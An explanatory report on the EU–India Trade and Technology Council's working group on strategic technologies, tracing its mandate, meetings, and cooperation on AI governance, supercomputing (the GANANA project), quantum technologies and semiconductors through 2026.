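# The EU–India Trade and Technology Council's Working Group on Strategic Technologies, Digital Governance and Digital Connectivity

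## The working group's mandate, leaders and meetings

The EU–India Trade and Technology Council (TTC) is a forum where European commissioners and Indian ministers discuss trade, technology and security. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, and Narendra Modi, Prime Minister of India, announced it on 25 April 2022, and the two sides set it up in February 2023. It was India's first council of this kind. The EU had started one with the United States in June 2021. Three groups of officials do the work between ministerial meetings. Working Group 1 covers "strategic technologies, digital governance and digital connectivity", including artificial intelligence, semiconductors, 6G and digital identity. The second group covers clean and green technologies, and the third covers trade, investment and supply chains. Negotiations on the EU–India free trade agreement remained separate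 from the TTC, as the European Commission explained in *EU-India* (2023), its press release on the launch.

*EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (Delivorias, 2024), a research note for the European Parliament, placed the TTC alongside the digital partnerships that the EU signed with Japan, Singapore and South Korea in 2022 and 2023. It also reported that some experts see the council as part of a joint effort to make the EU less dependent on China and India less dependent on Russia.

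### What the terms of reference allow

Working Group 1's mandate is a single paragraph in the TTC's terms of reference, which the Commission sent to the EU member states on 27 January 2023 with the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement on the establishment of the EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2023). The paragraph lists 5G and 6G mobile networks, artificial intelligence, research on high-performance computing (supercomputing) and quantum computing, semiconductors, cloud systems, cybersecurity, digital skills, digital platforms and start-ups. The list ends with "etc." On each subject, the group could work on research, rules, or building scientific and technical capacity. It could also discuss standards and certification for new technologies and exchange views on their political and security consequences.

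Nearly every verb in the paragraph is conditional. The group's work "may include" data governance and "could cover" the listed subjects. The firmest wording is that the group "would ensure" both sides carry out the digital part of the EU–India Connectivity Partnership, a 2021 framework for transport, energy, digital and people-to-people links. The rules for ministers use "will" instead, and the second working group, on clean technology, "should" focus on its subjects.

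The mandate does not require the group to take up every subject listed in 2023, and the group may add others. It soon added digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared systems for identity, payments and document exchange on which other services run. By January 2024 Delivorias counted work on connecting the two sides' DPI among the group's first three initiatives, alongside coordination on AI and on semiconductors. Cloud systems and digital platforms are on the 2023 list, but neither appears in the working group's part of the text that ministers adopted in February 2025, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Joint statement on the second meeting* (2025).

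The terms are just as loose about older bodies. The new group "could subsume" the India-EU Joint ICT Working Group and "could absorb" the EU-India Joint Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. The *Brief on India-EU Bilateral Relations*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs and dated July 2026, says that the TTC had subsumed several dialogues but does not name them. Its list of dialogues that still run includes neither the ICT group nor the AI task force, so the working group has probably taken in both, though neither side appears to have announced it. The list does include a separate dialogue on cyber issues, which gives cybersecurity a second official channel outside the working group.

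The terms set by the two sides in 2023 identify by portfolio the ministers and commissioners who chair the TTC, but name no chair for any working group. They set aside no money. The only guidance on timing is that groups meet "as often as necessary". The terms promise outreach to companies and civil society "at all levels" without giving a method, and they impose no duty to publish agendas, minutes or progress reports.

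Because Working Group 1 has no budget, it has to fund its work through other programmes. In February 2025 ministers gave a figure of about €60 million for joint research calls under the clean-technology group, with money from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and matching Indian funds. They named no sum for Working Group 1.

### Who leads the group

In practice, India's chair of Working Group 1 is the Secretary of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the ministry's most senior civil servant, according to an agency report published in Punjab Kesari as *India-EU Trade & Tech Council* at the time of the second ministerial meeting. India's Principal Scientific Adviser chairs the clean-technology group, and the Secretary of the Department of Commerce chairs the trade group. The EU's chair of Working Group 1 is the Director-General of DG CNECT, the Commission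 department for communications networks, content and technology.

S. Krishnan for MeitY and Roberto Viola for DG CNECT were the officeholders at the last meeting whose date is public, on 31 October 2025. Both still appear to be in post. IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026) quoted Krishnan as Secretary on 4 December 2026, and Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Tlc* quoted Viola as Director-General on 1 October.

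The politicians above them have changed more often. Under the terms of reference, the Indian co-chairs are the ministers for external affairs, for commerce and industry, and for electronics and information technology. Subrahmanyam Jaishankar (external affairs) and Piyush Goyal (commerce and industry) have co-chaired all three ministerial meetings. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, co-chaired the New Delhi meeting in 2025, but junior ministers, known as ministers of state, took the electronics seat at both Brussels meetings. Rajeev Chandrasekhar did so in 2023 and Jitin Prasada in 2026. An entirely new EU team took over after the first meeting.

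### One working cycle, from October 2025 to July 2026

Preparations for the third ministerial meeting began with an officials' meeting in Brussels on 31 October 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU-India discuss progress in shared digital priorities* (2025), officials reviewed every strand of the digital work and first considered what ministers might discuss in 2026. The agenda covered semiconductors, digital public infrastructure, digital skills, AI, high-performance and quantum computing, and standards for IT and telecoms. In The Tribune's *India, EU hold talks on strategic tech, digital governance*, an official also listed AI governance and cybersecurity frameworks. Neither account mentions a decision, a deadline or a document from the meeting.

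Between such meetings, specialists on each subject prepare items for their superiors to approve. They work in what the terms of reference call "technical work strands", which each working group is left to create. Finished items can be signed before the next ministerial meeting. For example, the two sides signed their arrangement on electronic signatures in January 2026, about six months before ministers met.

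The EU Delegation and MeitY held the first EU-India Tech Business Forum in New Delhi on 4 June 2026, with support from the Federation of European Business in India and the Indian software association NASSCOM. More than 100 European and Indian technology companies took part, according to EEAS's *EU and India Host First Tech Business Forum in New Delhi* (2026). They discussed semiconductors, AI, cybersecurity, data governance and DPI, with particular attention to standards and market access. Krishnan argued in his opening remarks that supply chains need to be diverse to be resilient, and that this makes the partnership "essential". The organisers expected the discussions to shape the next steps in digital cooperation, but they reported no deals or list of recommendations. An earlier stakeholder event, for the first two working groups, took place in May 2023 during the first ministerial meeting.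 The Indian co-chairs took part, according to an official release preserved as Tax Management India's *Stakeholders Event for Working Groups 1 & 2* (2023).

The drafting of the ministers' text then took a little over five weeks. The Commission negotiates with India, but the member states' governments, which sit in the Council of the European Union, follow the text as it develops. On 7 June the Council's secretariat circulated a notice, the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to start discussions with India on a Joint Statement* (2026). A first note preparing the approval followed on 18 June and a first draft on 19 June. A second draft and a second approval note came on 6 July, then two more drafts on 9 July, six days before the meeting. These dates are public because the Austrian parliament lists the EU documents it receives, among them the file for the Council of the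 European Union's *Third Meeting of the India-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2026). The drafts themselves carry the label LIMITE, which restricts their circulation, so outsiders can see that the text went through four versions but not what changed. (The title of the first approval note gives the date of the 2023 meeting, presumably left over from an older file.)

On 15 July ministers and commissioners met in Brussels and adopted the joint statement. The European Commission reported in *EU and India strengthen strategic partnership with third Trade and Technology Council* (2026) that ministers had told the three working groups to prioritise the agreed actions and report regularly on progress. It did not specify how often the groups should report or whether the reports would be public.

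The titles of both approval notes describe the joint statement as a "non-binding instrument", meaning that it records what the two sides intend to do but creates no legal rights or duties. If one side fails to deliver, the other can raise it at the next meeting but cannot take it to a court or arbitration panel. No parliament has to ratify the statement, whereas the free trade agreement needs both signature and ratification. In February 2025 the two sides "agreed to explore" joint research on chip design, and in the next sentence they wrote that they "shall promote" each other's semiconductor industries. The stronger verb does not make the second promise any more legally binding than the first. The pressure to keep both promises is political, because ministers who put their names to a statement have to meet again and account for it.

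### The dated record

| Date | Meeting | Place | EU side | Indian side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | First ministerial meeting | Brussels | Vestager, Dombrovskis | Jaishankar, Goyal, Chandrasekhar |
| 24 November 2023 | Stock-taking meeting | Online | Dombrovskis, Jourová | Jaishankar, Goyal, Vaishnaw |
| 28 February 2025 | Second ministerial meeting | New Delhi | Virkkunen, Šefčovič, Zaharieva | Jaishankar, Goyal, Vaishnaw |
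| 31 October 2025 | Working Group 1 | Brussels | Viola | Krishnan |
| 4 June 2026 | Tech Business Forum | New Delhi | EU Delegation | MeitY |
| 15 July 2026 | Third ministerial meeting | Brussels | Virkkunen, Šefčovič, Zaharieva | Jaishankar, Goyal, Prasada |
| 2027 | Fourth ministerial meeting (due) | New Delhi | | |

Only one row in the table is a meeting of the working group itself, though there have been others. In February 2023 the Commission expected all three groups to meet within two weeks. Vajiram & Ravi's *India-EU Trade and Technology Council*, from an Indian exam-preparation site, mentions meetings of all three before the first ministerial, but it is weak evidence and gives no dates. Neither side appears to have published the date of any Working Group 1 meeting other than the one in October 2025, so it is unknown how often the group meets or whether it met at all during 2024.

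The terms of reference call for ministers to meet at least once a year, alternating between the EU and India. The venues have alternated, but the gaps between meetings were about 21 months and then about 16. Counted by calendar year, ministers missed the requirement only in 2024. In New Delhi they also agreed to meet again within one year, but missed that deadline by four and a half months.

The online meeting of November 2023 could also be counted as a ministerial meeting. The Tribune's *Trade and technology at the core of India-EU strategic ties* (2023) calls it a "virtual ministerial meeting", and the terms of reference allow ministers to meet online. It also had some substance. Its main news was the semiconductor memorandum signed just beforehand, as Greater Kashmir's *India-EU Trade and Technology Council advances collaboration in virtual meeting* reported. Counting it shortens the longest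 gap between meetings to about 16 months. The two governments do not count it, since they call the February 2025 meeting the second. Either way, there was no ministerial meeting in 2024.

The year without a meeting was unplanned. Delivorias reported in January 2024 that the co-chairs would meet in India early that year, and The Tribune expected a meeting alongside an EU–India summit in 2024. That summit, the sixteenth, did not take place until January 2026. Both India and the EU held elections in the spring of 2024, and a new Commission took office that December, which probably accounts for much of the delay. The second gap has no such obvious explanation, though leaders spent part of it finishing the trade agreement.

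### Criticism of the pace, and the planned upgrade

The fullest outside assessment is *Tapping into the Momentum*, a policy brief by Kathuria and Sánchez-Cacicedo (2025) for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, published three months after the New Delhi meeting. They saw unusual political will on both sides but few tangible outcomes. They attributed the shortage of results partly to disagreements over international data flows, sustainability rules and intellectual property, and partly to how the work was organised. They found weak coordination within each side and between governments and companies, and they called the division into three working groups "artificial" because the interests at stake span all three. Officials working in separate groups may overlook a trade or security concern that later blocks a technology project.

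Kathuria and Sánchez-Cacicedo proposed a committee of senior leaders from both sides, with officials from the trade, technology, foreign affairs and security departments, to supervise implementation regularly. They modelled it partly on the US–India initiative on critical and emerging technology, which the two countries' national security councils ran. They judged that initiative more agile than the TTC.

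Public records of missed dates support the complaint about slow delivery, but the complaint about coordination is harder to test from outside. Nobody publishes the working groups' papers, and Kathuria and Sánchez-Cacicedo relied on published statements and interviews with outside experts. The overlaps are visible, though. Start-ups appear in the mandates of both the digital and the clean-technology groups, and Working Group 1 handles supply chains for semiconductors while the third group handles those for solar panels and medicines.

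On 27 January 2026, at their summit in New Delhi, EU and Indian leaders endorsed a joint strategic agenda, *Towards 2030* (narendramodi.in, 2026), which included a plan to strengthen the TTC. In July, ministers committed to finalising this upgrade by the end of 2026. The Commission said the upgrade would focus on strategic value chains and closer engagement with business. According to an agency report, *India-EU Trade and Technology Council ministerial meeting highlights progress on FTA* (Milwaukee Sun, 2026), India's foreign ministry added research and innovation and a place for start-ups.

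More contact with companies addresses one of the criticisms, and organising work around whole value chains could make the groups less separate. But the Commission's July announcement does not mention a supervising committee and keeps the three groups as they are.

The commissioners now talk mostly about delivery. In the *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioners Šefčovič and Zaharieva* after the July meeting, Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for research and start-ups, recalled an agreement in Delhi half a year earlier to make TTC meetings practical enough for citizens and businesses to see their value. She listed several results: negotiations on India's association to Horizon Europe, a start-up partnership, a hub for electric-vehicle charging technology, and the €60 million for joint research. These are research and clean-technology items, as her portfolio would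 suggest. Henna Virkkunen, who spoke for the digital side, cited the signature arrangement and a new office that helps Indian technology workers move to Europe. Most of her other items were plans. The EU and India "will work" towards an early-warning framework for chip supply and "will intensify" coordination on telecoms.

The upgrade was still outstanding in the autumn. On 9 November 2026, Sibi George of India's foreign ministry and Matti Maasikas of the EU's diplomatic service chaired the seventh India-EU Strategic Partnership Review Meeting in New Delhi, which reviewed the whole relationship. The two sides discussed the TTC under supply chains and economic security, and also covered AI, quantum technologies, DPI and advanced semiconductors. IANS's *India and EU review FTA, investment pact, IMEC at Strategic Partnership meeting* (2026), which reports on their joint press release, does not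 mention the upgrade.

António Costa, the President of the European Council, said at the end of October that Modi would come to Brussels in December to sign the trade agreement, according to IANS's *PM Modi to visit Brussels in December to sign India-EU FTA* (2026). The visit would be a natural occasion to adopt the upgrade. As of 5 December, there was no report that the visit had taken place or that the two sides had adopted the upgrade, and they had less than four weeks left to meet their own deadline.

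## Artificial intelligence, high-performance computing and quantum technologies

Working Group 1's mandate covers AI, high-performance computing (HPC) and quantum technologies, but progress on them has been very uneven. In HPC, the EU and India have a funded project, GANANA, with a work plan and partners on both continents. AI has appeared in all three joint statements, but the wording has changed each time and no budget has been announced. Quantum technologies disappeared from the working group's text in 2025 and returned in 2026.

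| Text | AI | HPC | Quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, May 2023 | Coordinate in a global AI partnership; explore work on trustworthy AI | Carry out research projects on climate, hazards, bioinformatics and drugs | Named in the same projects |
| Joint statement, February 2025 | AI Office and India AI Mission to work on research questions, language models and tools for responsible AI | Build on existing research in three fields | Absent |
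| Leaders' strategic agenda, January 2026 | Language models, datasets and public uses; safety, testing and evaluation | Shared access to machines, common benchmarks, joint doctorates, co-funding | Promote joint research |
| Joint statement, July 2026 | AI adoption, possibly in healthcare; explore a joint roadmap | Reflect on further work, including a coordinated project | Explore cooperation |

### From a global forum to two agencies

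In 2023 ministers planned to coordinate on AI mainly through the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that India, the EU and 13 other founding members launched in June 2020 to connect AI research with policy. According to the joint statement, as quoted in Daily Excelsior's *India, EU committed to deepening partnership*, India and the EU would work together as GPAI members and also look into direct cooperation on trustworthy and responsible AI. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, GPAI's members merged it with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The merged partnership kept the GPAI name, and India remained a member.

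In the February 2025 joint statement, published by the EEAS, ministers gave AI cooperation to the European AI Office and the India AI Mission. The two bodies agreed to exchange information on "common open research questions for developing trustworthy AI" and to cooperate more on large language models. They also planned joint projects, such as tools and frameworks for ethical and responsible AI. The statement does not mention GPAI.

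The EU's AI Office is largely a regulator, while the India AI Mission is a spending programme. The Commission set up the AI Office within DG CNECT in 2024. It supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and also supports AI development in Europe. India's cabinet approved the India AI Mission in March 2024 with about 10,370 crore rupees (roughly €1.1 billion) over five years. The Mission pays for subsidised computing power, datasets, Indian-built models, training and start-ups, along with a smaller strand on safe and trusted AI. It belongs to MeitY, so both bodies answer to the departments that co-chair Working Group 1. That should make cooperation easy to arrange, although AI Office officials who supervise model providers have no exact counterparts in the Mission.

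India's AI Safety Institute, which MeitY announced in January 2025, is a closer match for the AI Office's technical work. EU and Indian leaders added the institute to this cooperation in the strategic agenda they endorsed at their January 2026 summit, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *EU-India Summit (New Delhi, 27 January 2026)* (2026). The agenda calls for closer collaboration between the AI Office, India's AI mission and the safety institute to "expand AI safety, testing, and evaluation". A separate item covers language models, multilingual datasets and AI for healthcare, agriculture and climate action.

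At the third ministerial meeting, the EU side did not publicise any joint tool, framework or model that the cooperation may have produced. Neither the European Commission's announcement of the meeting nor Virkkunen's remarks name the AI Office or the India AI Mission.

The two sides held joint panels at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, including one on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they meet their duties under EU law. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only the most advanced models. The code is relevant to Indian developers because EU rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Officials can use such panels to explain these rules, but the panels do not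 commit either side to adopting them.

### What a joint roadmap could reconcile

Ministers at the July 2026 meeting agreed only to explore an "AI roadmap", which The Tribune's *India, EU reaffirm strategic partnership at 3rd Trade and Technology Council* listed among the main points. The roadmap's scope would depend on how far the EU and India can reconcile their very different systems of rules.

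The EU has a general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and medical devices. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can fine model providers that break these rules.

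India chose to rely on its existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumers, which apply to AI as they do to other technology. In the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, MeitY set out principles and voluntary measures, and judged that the country did not need a separate AI law at that point. India has added binding rules where it saw a specific harm, requiring online platforms in February 2026 to label synthetic audio, images and video.

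The EU and India could align parts of their AI governance without either side changing its law. Both want AI-generated content to be labelled, so they could agree on technical formats for the labels. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents in certain cases, and the Indian guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents, so common definitions would make their records comparable. The AI Office and India's safety institute could also develop shared tests, especially for Indian languages, which developers often test less thoroughly than English.

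A non-binding TTC roadmap could not exempt Indian companies from the AI Act or oblige India to pass a similar law. It also could not by itself allow Indian laboratories to certify high-risk systems for the European market, because the Act permits bodies outside the EU to do so only under an agreement between the EU and their country. A roadmap might still make compliance cheaper for Indian exporters by reducing duplicate testing.

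### A retreat from safety, or a move to practical work?

The sequence of joint statements could suggest that the EU and India have lost interest in AI safety. The 2023 text was about trustworthy and responsible AI. In 2025, ministers restated their commitment to "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI and named research questions as a subject for cooperation. By July 2026, the emphasis had moved to adoption, and the Commission described the AI work as "exploring best practices for AI innovation, such as in healthcare".

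The January 2026 agenda makes it hard to argue that ministers are retreating from AI safety work. Its passage on safety, testing and evaluation is more specific than anything in the 2023 or 2025 joint statements, and leaders endorsed it less than six months before the July meeting. They also made the TTC responsible for reviewing progress on the agenda's technology chapter, so the ministers who wrote about healthcare in July must also account for the safety work. It is also unclear what they would be retreating from, since the 2025 statement promised information exchange and joint tools but ministers announced no funded programme of safety research.

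In July, Virkkunen said the EU and India were moving "from dialogue to practical cooperation", with follow-up actions on subjects from AI to 6G. Healthcare would be a sensible place to start because it was already among the public uses of AI in the January agenda, and both sides have health systems that could test a tool and measure whether it helps patients.

The wording on AI, however, does not yet describe practical work. Exploring best practices is a looser task than developing tools, which was the 2025 plan, and the Commission's announcement gives no lead institution, budget or deadline for it. The texts support only the conclusion that ministers shifted their emphasis towards using AI while the leaders' safety commitment remained in place. A joint evaluation by the AI Office and India's safety institute would show that the two sides are acting on that commitment, and a hospital trial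 with named partners would show practical cooperation.

### GANANA, a promise that became a project

GANANA, a funded supercomputing project whose name comes from a Sanskrit word for calculation, grew out of a document older than the working group. On 21 November 2022, MeitY and DG CNECT signed an "Intent of Cooperation" on HPC, weather extremes and climate modelling, and quantum technologies. Roberto Viola, who now co-chairs Working Group 1, signed for the EU, as reported in the European Commission's *India and EU sign Intent for Cooperation agreement in high performance computing* (2022). Ministers took up this cooperation in May 2023 and promised to carry out joint research projects.

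Little happened in public for the next nine months, and Digital Watch's *India and the EU collaborate on High-Performance Computing* describes progress as stalled until February 2024, when the EU opened its call for proposals. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers, offered up to €5 million and set a deadline of 7 May, according to EuroHPC JU's *New Call Supporting EU-India Cooperation* (2024). MeitY then issued a matching call for Indian researchers, which also asked for integrated early-warning systems covering several kinds of natural hazard.

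Under the EU's conditions, set out in CORDIS's *India-EU*, applicants had to work in three fields: biomedical and life sciences, natural hazards, and weather and climate modelling. Most of the resources had to go into improving specific software, with measurable targets, and fundamental research was out of scope. Indian partners would receive no EU money and had to bring their own funding. Each side was also expected to reserve time for the other's researchers on its supercomputers, including AIRAWAT in India and LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 in Europe.

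GANANA started on 1 February 2025, just over 26 months after the signing ceremony. Its budget is €4,999,523, according to EuroHPC JU. KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, coordinates the European side, which has 11 institutions in seven countries. These include supercomputing centres in Barcelona and Bologna and the French computer maker Bull. The Indian institutions include the state computing research centre C-DAC, the national weather service, and research institutes for seismology and immunology.

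At the ministerial meeting four weeks after GANANA started, the EU and India confirmed that both would fund it. The European Commission's *Key outcomes of the second EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2025) gives the EU's contribution but not India's, so the project's total funding is unclear. The Commission also expected GANANA to help both sides build capacity for AI applications.

KTH is speeding up GROMACS, a widely used program that simulates how molecules move, and is helping to develop an AI method for predicting which protein fragments will provoke an immune response. These predictions can help researchers choose vaccine targets. Bergh (2025) described both tasks in *GANANA*, an account of the project's launch.

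The Italian climate research centre CMCC leads a study of Pune, a large city in western India. Its researchers plan to adapt a regional climate model to C-DAC's computers and run it at a resolution of about 2 kilometres, fine enough to represent the effects of the city itself. The simulations would cover about 61 years, made up of a historical period, one future scenario and a year for the model to settle. According to CMCC's *GANANA*, the number of years may change with the model's performance and the computing time C-DAC can provide through the shared access that the call asked for.

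CMCC gives the end date as 31 January 2028, which matches the 36 months in the call, but EuroHPC JU gives 31 December 2028. The later date could reflect an extension or an error.

There is still little evidence of results from GANANA. In its first months the project set up channels for collaboration and held a launch symposium in Stockholm on 6 and 7 May 2025, with all ten European partners (by Bergh's count) and three Indian ones. CMCC's *Discover GANANA* (2026) announced a webinar for 3 July 2026 at which the European and Indian coordinators, Rossen Apostolov and Manoj Khare, would present the first year's achievements and challenges, but it did not list those achievements. The project is funded and under way, but its scientific value has yet to be shown, which is not a sign of failure for a software project less than halfway through its term.

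Leaders already want to go further, and their January 2026 agenda lists common benchmarks, researcher exchanges, joint doctoral programmes and co-funding to turn prototypes into working systems. It also lists reciprocal access to facilities, which the 2024 call was supposed to arrange, so access may still be limited in practice. A footnote states that the agenda creates no financial commitments. In July ministers agreed to "reflect on" further HPC work, including a coordinated project on natural hazards, climate change and bioinformatics. These are GANANA's three fields, and the Commission's wording does not make clear whether ministers meant GANANA or a successor. The second working group is handling India's planned association with Horizon Europe, which could make a successor easier to fund by letting Indian institutions take part on an equal footing.

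### Quantum technologies, dropped and restored

Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to perform certain calculations that would take ordinary computers far too long. The EU and India have discussed working on them together since a leaders' meeting in May 2021, and the 2022 Intent of Cooperation had quantum technologies in its title. In May 2023 ministers wrote that the two sides "will undertake" research projects on quantum and high-performance computing, the firmest wording on quantum in any of the joint statements.

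When EuroHPC JU launched its call in February 2024, its press release still listed quantum computing applications as a field of common interest. The detailed conditions for applicants omitted quantum and required work in the three other fields, and GANANA was built around those. A year later, ministers listed AI, semiconductors, HPC and 6G as the advanced technologies for Working Group 1, but not quantum.

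Neither side appears to have explained the omission. Quantum technology may have been hard to fit into a call about improving existing software, since it still had few useful applications. Security may also have played a part, because large quantum computers could break widely used encryption and governments restrict exports of some quantum hardware. A lack of domestic funding is a less likely explanation, since the EU launched a ten-year, €1 billion quantum research programme in 2018 and India approved a national quantum mission of about 6,000 crore rupees (roughly €670 million) in April 2023.

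Quantum technologies were back on the officials' agenda by October 2025. In January 2026 leaders promised to promote joint quantum research and, in the same chapter of their agenda, to protect critical technologies together. The Commission's July announcement lists quantum among the fields where cooperation will "step up", but its more detailed paragraphs on digital work include no quantum project. Ministers had agreed to explore cooperation, a weaker commitment than the one they made in 2023.

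European and Indian researchers discussed quantum technologies again at a conference in New Delhi on 2 and 3 November 2026, alongside AI, HPC, semiconductors and 6G. C-DAC organised it with the Indian Institute of Technology Guwahati and INPACE, a project that supports the EU's digital partnerships in the Indo-Pacific. INPACE's *EU-India Digital Cooperation Conference 2026 Brings Together European and Indian Stakeholders* (2026) presents the event as a way to support Working Group 1 and look for joint research opportunities. Any resulting quantum project would still need an EU budget and a matching Indian call, as GANANA received in 2024.

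## Semiconductors, 6G and cybersecurity

In November 2023 the European Commission and the Indian government signed a memorandum of understanding (MoU) on semiconductors, and the working group's later semiconductor plans build on it. The main signed document on 6G is an agreement between two industry associations. The working group has announced nothing comparable on cybersecurity, which the EU and India mostly discuss outside the group.

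### The 2023 semiconductor memorandum

At the first ministerial meeting, in May 2023, the two sides agreed to coordinate their chip policies and to aim for an agreement by September, OrissaPost reported. Marchal's *EU and India to conclude Memorandum of Understanding on semiconductors*, published by Agence Europe, reports that a 10 May draft of the joint statement already included this deadline. EU member states cleared the negotiations only on 14 July, according to Agence Europe's *Council gives green light for negotiations with New Delhi* (2023), and the agreement was signed about two months late.

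Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, signed the memorandum for the Commission, and Ashwini Vaishnaw signed for India. Sources give different dates for the signing. The Indian government gives 21 November in PMIndia's *Cabinet approves MoU between India and the European Commission on Working Arrangements*, and the EU advisory service IP Helpdesk repeats that date in *Cabinet approves Memorandum of Understanding between India and the European Commission* (2024). Research Professional News gives 23 November. The Austrian research portal era.gv.at, in *EU and India sign agreement on semiconductors* (2023), gives 24 November, the day of the ministers' online stock-taking meeting. Breton and Vaishnaw may have signed on different days, with the announcement held back for the meeting.

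According to the Commission's press release, which IEU Monitoring reproduced, the EU and India intend to exchange information about their chip industries and look for research that universities, institutes and companies could do together. They also intend to promote skills through workshops, partnerships and direct investment, and to tell each other about public subsidies. The research subjects include advanced packaging, chip design, raw materials and more sustainable production, according to era.gv.at.

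The subsidy clause addresses a source of friction between the EU and India, which both use public money to attract chip factories. If neither knows what the other is offering, they can end up bidding for the same investor or paying for more capacity than the market needs. But the clause covers only information about subsidies already granted, so one side may learn of a payment too late to respond. Neither the February 2025 joint statement nor the January 2026 strategic agenda mentions chip subsidies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange has happened.

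The memorandum does not oblige either side to pay for research, buy the other's chips or supply chips during a shortage. According to PMIndia, it took effect on signature and runs until both sides confirm they have met its aims or one of them stops taking part. Officials promised to meet regularly and report to the TTC.

The Commission had agreed a similar text with Japan's economy ministry (METI) a few months earlier. METI's *Memorandum of Cooperation on Semiconductors* (2023) also covers research, skills and subsidies. Its funding terms are just as cautious, since everything in it depends on available resources. However, its first item is an early-warning mechanism for the supply chain, through which governments alert each other to signs of a shortage, such as a factory fire or a new export restriction, so that manufacturers have time to find other suppliers. The Commission's summary of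 the Indian memorandum lists no such mechanism. Virkkunen promised to work on one with India in July 2026, about three years after the text with Japan.

### Research plans in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 ministers named chip design and "heterogeneous integration" among the subjects for possible joint research. Heterogeneous integration means making several chips separately, each with the process that suits it best, and joining them in one package. A car radar, for example, could combine a radio chip from one factory with a processor from another. The technique suits international cooperation because the partners do not need the same kind of factory.

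Ministers also promised in 2025 a "dedicated programme" of semiconductor talent exchanges for students and young professionals, according to the joint statement that the EEAS published. In January 2026 leaders still listed talent exchanges as something to be done, and in her July remarks Virkkunen mentioned capacity building in semiconductors but no exchange programme, so the programme had probably not started by then.

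The leaders' agenda, which the Council of the European Union circulated, has three main passages on chips. In one, leaders promised to implement the 2023 memorandum, by then more than two years old. In another, they promised to work on designing and prototyping chips for AI, using India's design skills and the EU's research facilities. In the third, they promised a "comprehensive semiconductor collaboration framework" covering research, talent, manufacturing, packaging and supply chains. The passages overlap heavily, and the agenda does not explain what the framework would add to the memorandum.

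At the July 2026 ministerial meeting, ministers agreed to explore narrower cooperation between design facilities under the India Semiconductor Mission, which runs India's chip programme, and pilot lines under the EU Chips Act, The Tribune reported. They also planned to cooperate on advanced manufacturing and supplies of critical minerals. The European Commission added that the two sides would help companies invest in each other's chip and electronics industries.

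### From an Indian design to a European prototype

Most chip designers work in software and own no factory. To turn a design into a chip, they need a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that describes one manufacturing process. The kit contains rules, such as the minimum width and spacing of wires, and mathematical models of the transistors, which let designers simulate a circuit before production. Switching to a different process usually means redoing much of the work, so choosing a kit largely means choosing a manufacturer.

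A pilot line is a small production line used to prepare laboratory research for factory production. Engineers use industrial equipment to test new processes and make prototypes on whole wafers, the discs of silicon or other material from which manufacturers cut chips. They leave mass production to others. Few companies could afford such a line alone. In a 2022 text on the draft Chips Act, the Council of the European Union cited the "very high costs" of building advanced testing facilities and called for partnerships with countries outside the EU.

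The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted the act in 2023. The pilot lines funded under it include one for the most advanced processes at the Belgian research centre imec. Another, led by Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, specialises in packaging and heterogeneous integration, which would fit the research that ministers proposed in 2025.

Even with a kit and a pilot line, a prototype is expensive, mainly because of the masks. These are patterned plates that a machine uses to print each layer of the circuit onto the wafer, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. A set of masks costs the same whether the line makes ten chips or ten million. Designers can split this cost by sharing a "shuttle" run, also called a multi-project wafer. An Indian team using one would typically go through these steps:

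1. The team signs a confidentiality agreement and receives the pilot line's PDK.
2. It designs and simulates the circuit, then uses software to check the layout against the rules in the kit.
3. It books an area on the next shuttle and sends in the layout before the closing date.
4. Engineers at the pilot line place the layout beside those of other teams on one set of masks and make a small batch of wafers.
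5. They cut up the wafers and send each team its own chips, which the team tests against its simulations.

If the masks and wafers cost €1 million and 20 teams took equal areas, each team would pay €50,000 instead of €1 million, plus packaging and testing. These figures are illustrative, and real costs vary enormously with the process. However, each team gets few chips and has to work to the shuttle's timetable. A team that finds a serious mistake has to pay for a place on a later run.

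Ministers have agreed only to explore the link, and have not announced that it will include shuttle runs. The Tribune names no facility on either side. One plausible Indian partner is C-DAC's ChipIN Centre, because it already gives universities and start-ups shared access to design software. The two sides would have to agree on what Indian users pay, who owns the results and which kits Indian teams may see. Access to kits could be sensitive, because a kit for an advanced process contains commercial secrets and may be subject to export controls.

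The law behind the pilot lines may also change. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), proposed on 3 June 2026, six weeks before the ministerial meeting, would repeal and replace the 2023 act. The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states, and the final text could affect the terms on which Indian teams use the lines.

### The Semicon India roundtable and the chip industry

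Ministers also agreed to hold a joint India–EU roundtable during Semicon India 2026, a chip industry conference scheduled for 17 to 19 September. The conference took place in New Delhi (IANS, *India emerging as key semiconductor hub*, 2026), but it is unclear whether the roundtable did. SEMICON India's *Draft Agenda* lists "Country Roundtable" among its themes and an hour for embassies on the last day, but no India–EU session by name. No outcome of a roundtable appears to be public.

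The conference's draft agenda lists the Dutch company ASML and Germany's Infineon among the speakers for the opening session. ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto wafers, and earlier in 2026 it signed an MoU with Tata Electronics to help the Indian company set up its chip factory. Bhandari (2026), in *India's Semiconductor Ecosystem Is Maturing*, attributed the deal to commercial logic and to an Indian industry that had taken years to develop.

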